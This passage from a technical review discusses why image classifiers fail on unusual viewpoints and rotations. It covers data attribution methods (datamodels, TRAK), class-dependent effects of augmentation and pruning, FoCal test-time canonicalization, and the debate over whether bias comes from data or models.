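| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 61.0% | 50.3% |

The largest gain, on ImageNet-V+, is the least trustworthy because the training pictures include objects from IM3D, the source of the objects in ImageNet-V+. The gain on photographs with unfamiliar poses was 6 points. With the strongest starting model, a large version of MetaCLIP, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 75.4% on ImageNet-V+ but fell from 58.9% to 57.0% on the OOD-CV poses and from 48.1% to 46.4% on MIRO.

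Changing the data can also lower a model's performance. Ruan and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 lost only 2.6 points on average under other kinds of change, but that average combines a drop of nearly 11 points on ImageNet-R with a rise of 8 points on another test.

They also kept the data fixed and changed the training method. Fine-tuning the large OpenCLIP model with only the matching loss left its average over all the tests at 61.9%, the same as before, while the full method raised it to 65.1%. The new pictures alone did not improve the overall average, though the matching loss may have raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others, leaving the average unchanged.

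None of these tests isolates categories that were absent from the added pictures. The training set has 1,600 categories, so the added pictures probably included new views of many test classes.

### Tracing an error to training pictures

Retraining once for every suspected gap is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result. A datamodel predicts how a network would respond to one particular test picture if it had trained on a different subset S of the training set. The simplest kind is linear:

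margin(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training pictures i in S

Here θᵢ estimates how much training picture i adds to the test picture's margin. Researchers find these numbers by training many networks on random subsets of the training pictures, recording the margin each time and fitting the formula to the results.

Suppose the test picture shows a kettle from behind and has a margin of 0.8. The training set has 60 rear views, each with a θ of 0.02. Removing all 60 should lower the margin by 1.2, to −0.4, and the network would misclassify the picture.

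*Datamodels* (2022) tested such predictions on CIFAR-10. It took subsets not used in the fitting, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the networks' margins for each test image. The linear predictions matched these averages almost perfectly, even for individual test images.

This accuracy applies to random subsets, such as a random half of the training set. The chance that a random half leaves out all 60 rear views is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, so the subsets used for fitting would include nothing like that removal. The prediction of −0.4 also assumes that 60 small effects add up, but they might not, because the first few rear views could matter much more than the last few.

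A datamodel also has no θ for a picture that was never in the training set. If the set has no rear views, the method can show which front views, or which jugs, push the network towards its wrong answer, but it can't estimate the effect rear views would have had, which is what we need to know when a cell is empty.

Estimating datamodels also takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so each datamodel has 50,000 unknowns, and each trained network supplies one equation. Assuming that most of the unknowns are zero means fewer networks are needed, but still many.

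Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) developed *TRAK*, a method that needs less computation. It starts from a trained network and calculates a gradient for each picture, which lists how the output for that picture would change if each weight changed slightly. Random projection shortens these long lists while roughly preserving the similarities between them. The method then treats the network as a linear model with the shortened gradients as its inputs, and uses a standard formula for linear models to estimate the effect of removing a training picture. Averaging over several trained networks makes the estimates more stable.

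The linear approximation is most accurate when changing the data would move the weights only a little. Adding a whole set of new viewpoints might lead the network to learn different features, which the existing network's gradients would not reflect.

### The same photographs with a different procedure

If a change in training alters which classes fail while the set of photographs stays the same, a gap in the photographs can't be the whole explanation. Augmentation, which alters pictures at random during training, can have this effect. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that random cropping, which usually raises average accuracy, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Weight decay, which does not alter the pictures, also had uneven effects across classes.

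Some of these losses come partly from the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, checked the affected classes against labels that allow several correct answers per picture. Most of the classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine details. Augmentation changed which of two closely related names the network preferred, so measured errors rose for one class and fell for the other. Some losses remained even with the more generous labels.

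Augmentation could also count as a change of data, since the network trains on cropped pictures. Pruning changes only the model. It removes many of a network's weights, usually the smallest, so that the network needs fewer computing resources to run. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruned networks could keep almost the same average accuracy while losing much more on some classes and on a small set of pictures. Many of those pictures were unusual examples of their class or had doubtful labels.

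The pruned and unpruned networks had the same training set, so pruning caused the additional errors. But the training set may help explain which images were affected. If a class has few unusual examples, a network may recognise them only with weights that contribute little to recognising other images, and pruning tends to remove such weights. With more unusual examples in the training set, the pruned network might still have recognised those images. Pruning networks trained with and without the extra examples would test this. The pruned and unpruned networks would be the two models in the design above.

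### Turning the picture before classifying it

Another approach changes the input picture and leaves the training data and the classifier as they are. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes FoCal, a method that converts an unusual picture into a more typical one before classification. It generates several versions of the picture, gives each a score called its energy, and passes the version with the lowest energy to the classifier.

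The energy is meant to be low for pictures that resemble common photographs. One part is the mean of CLIP's class scores minus half their maximum, so it is lower for a version that matches one class much better than the rest. The other part comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Its error in removing noise tends to be smaller on familiar kinds of picture.

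Rotation within the picture is the simplest case. If the method tries eight rotations 45° apart, it compares the same eight versions of the image whichever one it receives, apart from corners lost to cropping. It therefore picks the same version each time, and the classifier gives the same answer for all eight, though that answer can still be wrong.

Singhal and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. The last column shows the accuracy if someone turned every picture back by exactly the right angle:

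| Classifier | Upright, no correction | Rotated, no correction | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, FoCal | Rotated, exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.4% | 58.8% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

Exactly undoing the rotation restores almost all the performance lost to it. This correction adds no information about the object and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so the classifier must already have learned to recognize the classes, but failed to do so when the objects were unusually rotated.

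FoCal recovers about half of ResNet-50's loss, but it also turns some upright pictures the wrong way. For ResNet-50, the gain outweighs the harm only if more than about 40% of the pictures come from the randomly rotated set. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%.

This success does not rule out the training data as a cause. When Singhal and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on rotated pictures was 72.0% with rotated training pictures, 72.1% with FoCal instead, and 73.2% with both. The two methods worked about equally well and combining them added little, so they probably correct many of the same errors.

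A change of viewpoint is harder to undo, because a photograph of a kettle's back doesn't show its front. FoCal uses TRELLIS, a program that generates a 3D model from one picture, and then renders 60 views of that model. The classifier is a version of CLIP adapted to pictures without backgrounds. On 3D models from the Objaverse collection, accuracy on the worst of 36 views of each object rose from 12% to 62%.

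The choice of test objects partly explains this. Singhal and colleagues kept an object only if the classifier recognised it in at least a tenth of its views and predicted one class clearly more often than any other. This left 14,789 of about 46,000 objects, so the test mostly excluded objects that the classifier could not recognise from any viewpoint.

Most of the improvement on the worst views also came from switching to a different view, rather than from finding a typical one. Picking one of the 60 generated views at random gave 56%, and picking the one with the lowest energy gave 62%. Choosing by energy mattered more when results were averaged over all the starting views, where a random choice gave 68% and FoCal gave 80%.

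Selection had a similar effect with video frames of real objects. The researchers chose frames in which the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.3, from videos where it gave more than 0.8 in another frame. Its accuracy on the chosen frames was 5.7%. Rotating each frame at random raised this to 38.8%, always using the same generated view gave 45.9%, and FoCal reached 49.5%. Many of these frames must have been close to ones the classifier gets right, so almost any change could help.

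The viewpoint results also depend on additional training data. TRELLIS learned the shapes of objects partly from Objaverse, the source of the first test. When it fills in the hidden front of a kettle, it draws on images that may not have been in the classifier's training data. The classifier could name the object once it had a better view, but producing that view required knowledge from another model.

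Accidental views limit the method further, since a generator given an edge-on view of a painting must fill in the picture itself. Even in real videos, where backgrounds help, Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that CLIP's top prediction was correct for 78.6% of stable views and 48.4% of accidental ones.

FoCal took about 13 seconds per picture for changes of viewpoint, so using it only on unusual views would save time. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise an unstable view from a network's features for a single picture. The classifiers were right 82% to 97% of the time on renderings and 72% to 77% on video frames. Such a classifier might help select which pictures to run FoCal on, though it would miss views that the network consistently gets wrong.

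### Is bias a data problem?

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker argues that a model can amplify the bias in its training set. Choices such as the architecture, the amount of compression and the length of training can enlarge the differences between groups, so developers who treat bias only as a matter of data overlook causes they control. Collecting balanced data is also difficult when nobody has labelled the features that matter, such as viewpoint.

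In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. To find out why CLIP loses less accuracy than earlier classifiers when test pictures differ from ImageNet's, they varied the size of the training set, the source of its pictures, the use of language in training and in testing, and the loss function. CLIP's more diverse training pictures explained most of the advantage, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

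These findings concern different outcomes. Fang and colleagues compared how well whole models keep their average accuracy when the pictures change, while Hooker considers which groups within a dataset get the errors. A procedure can shift errors from one group to another without changing the average. Wen and colleagues traced part of CLIP's tolerance of unequal class sizes to its training task, even though Fang and colleagues found that this task had little effect on robustness to new kinds of picture.

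Whether data explains most of a difference also depends on which datasets and models someone compares. In the invented kettle example, the average data effect is 40 points and the average model effect is 25. If the second dataset had only a few rear views, the data effect might be 10 points, and the model would seem to matter more. Fang and colleagues compared very different image sources, so their result does not show that data would also explain most of the difference when the sources are two similar web collections.

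The viewpoint experiments support part of each position. Adding views raised accuracy on new rendered objects by at least 50 points for both of VIAT's main networks, whose accuracies differed by 20 to 24 points. This suggests that data was the larger cause of those failures. But *Omniview-Tuning* improved its overall average only when it also changed the loss, and the method's benefit on ImageNet-V+ differed fourfold between architectures.

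Hooker's argument has good support for classes of equal size. With the same starting photographs, Benz and colleagues' adversarial training widened the gaps between CIFAR-10 classes, while class-specific margins slightly narrowed the gaps between ImageNet classes.

FoCal changes the procedure but not the classifier's weights or training set. It moves a picture from a viewpoint with few training pictures of its class to one with more. This is not possible if the class has few training pictures from every viewpoint.
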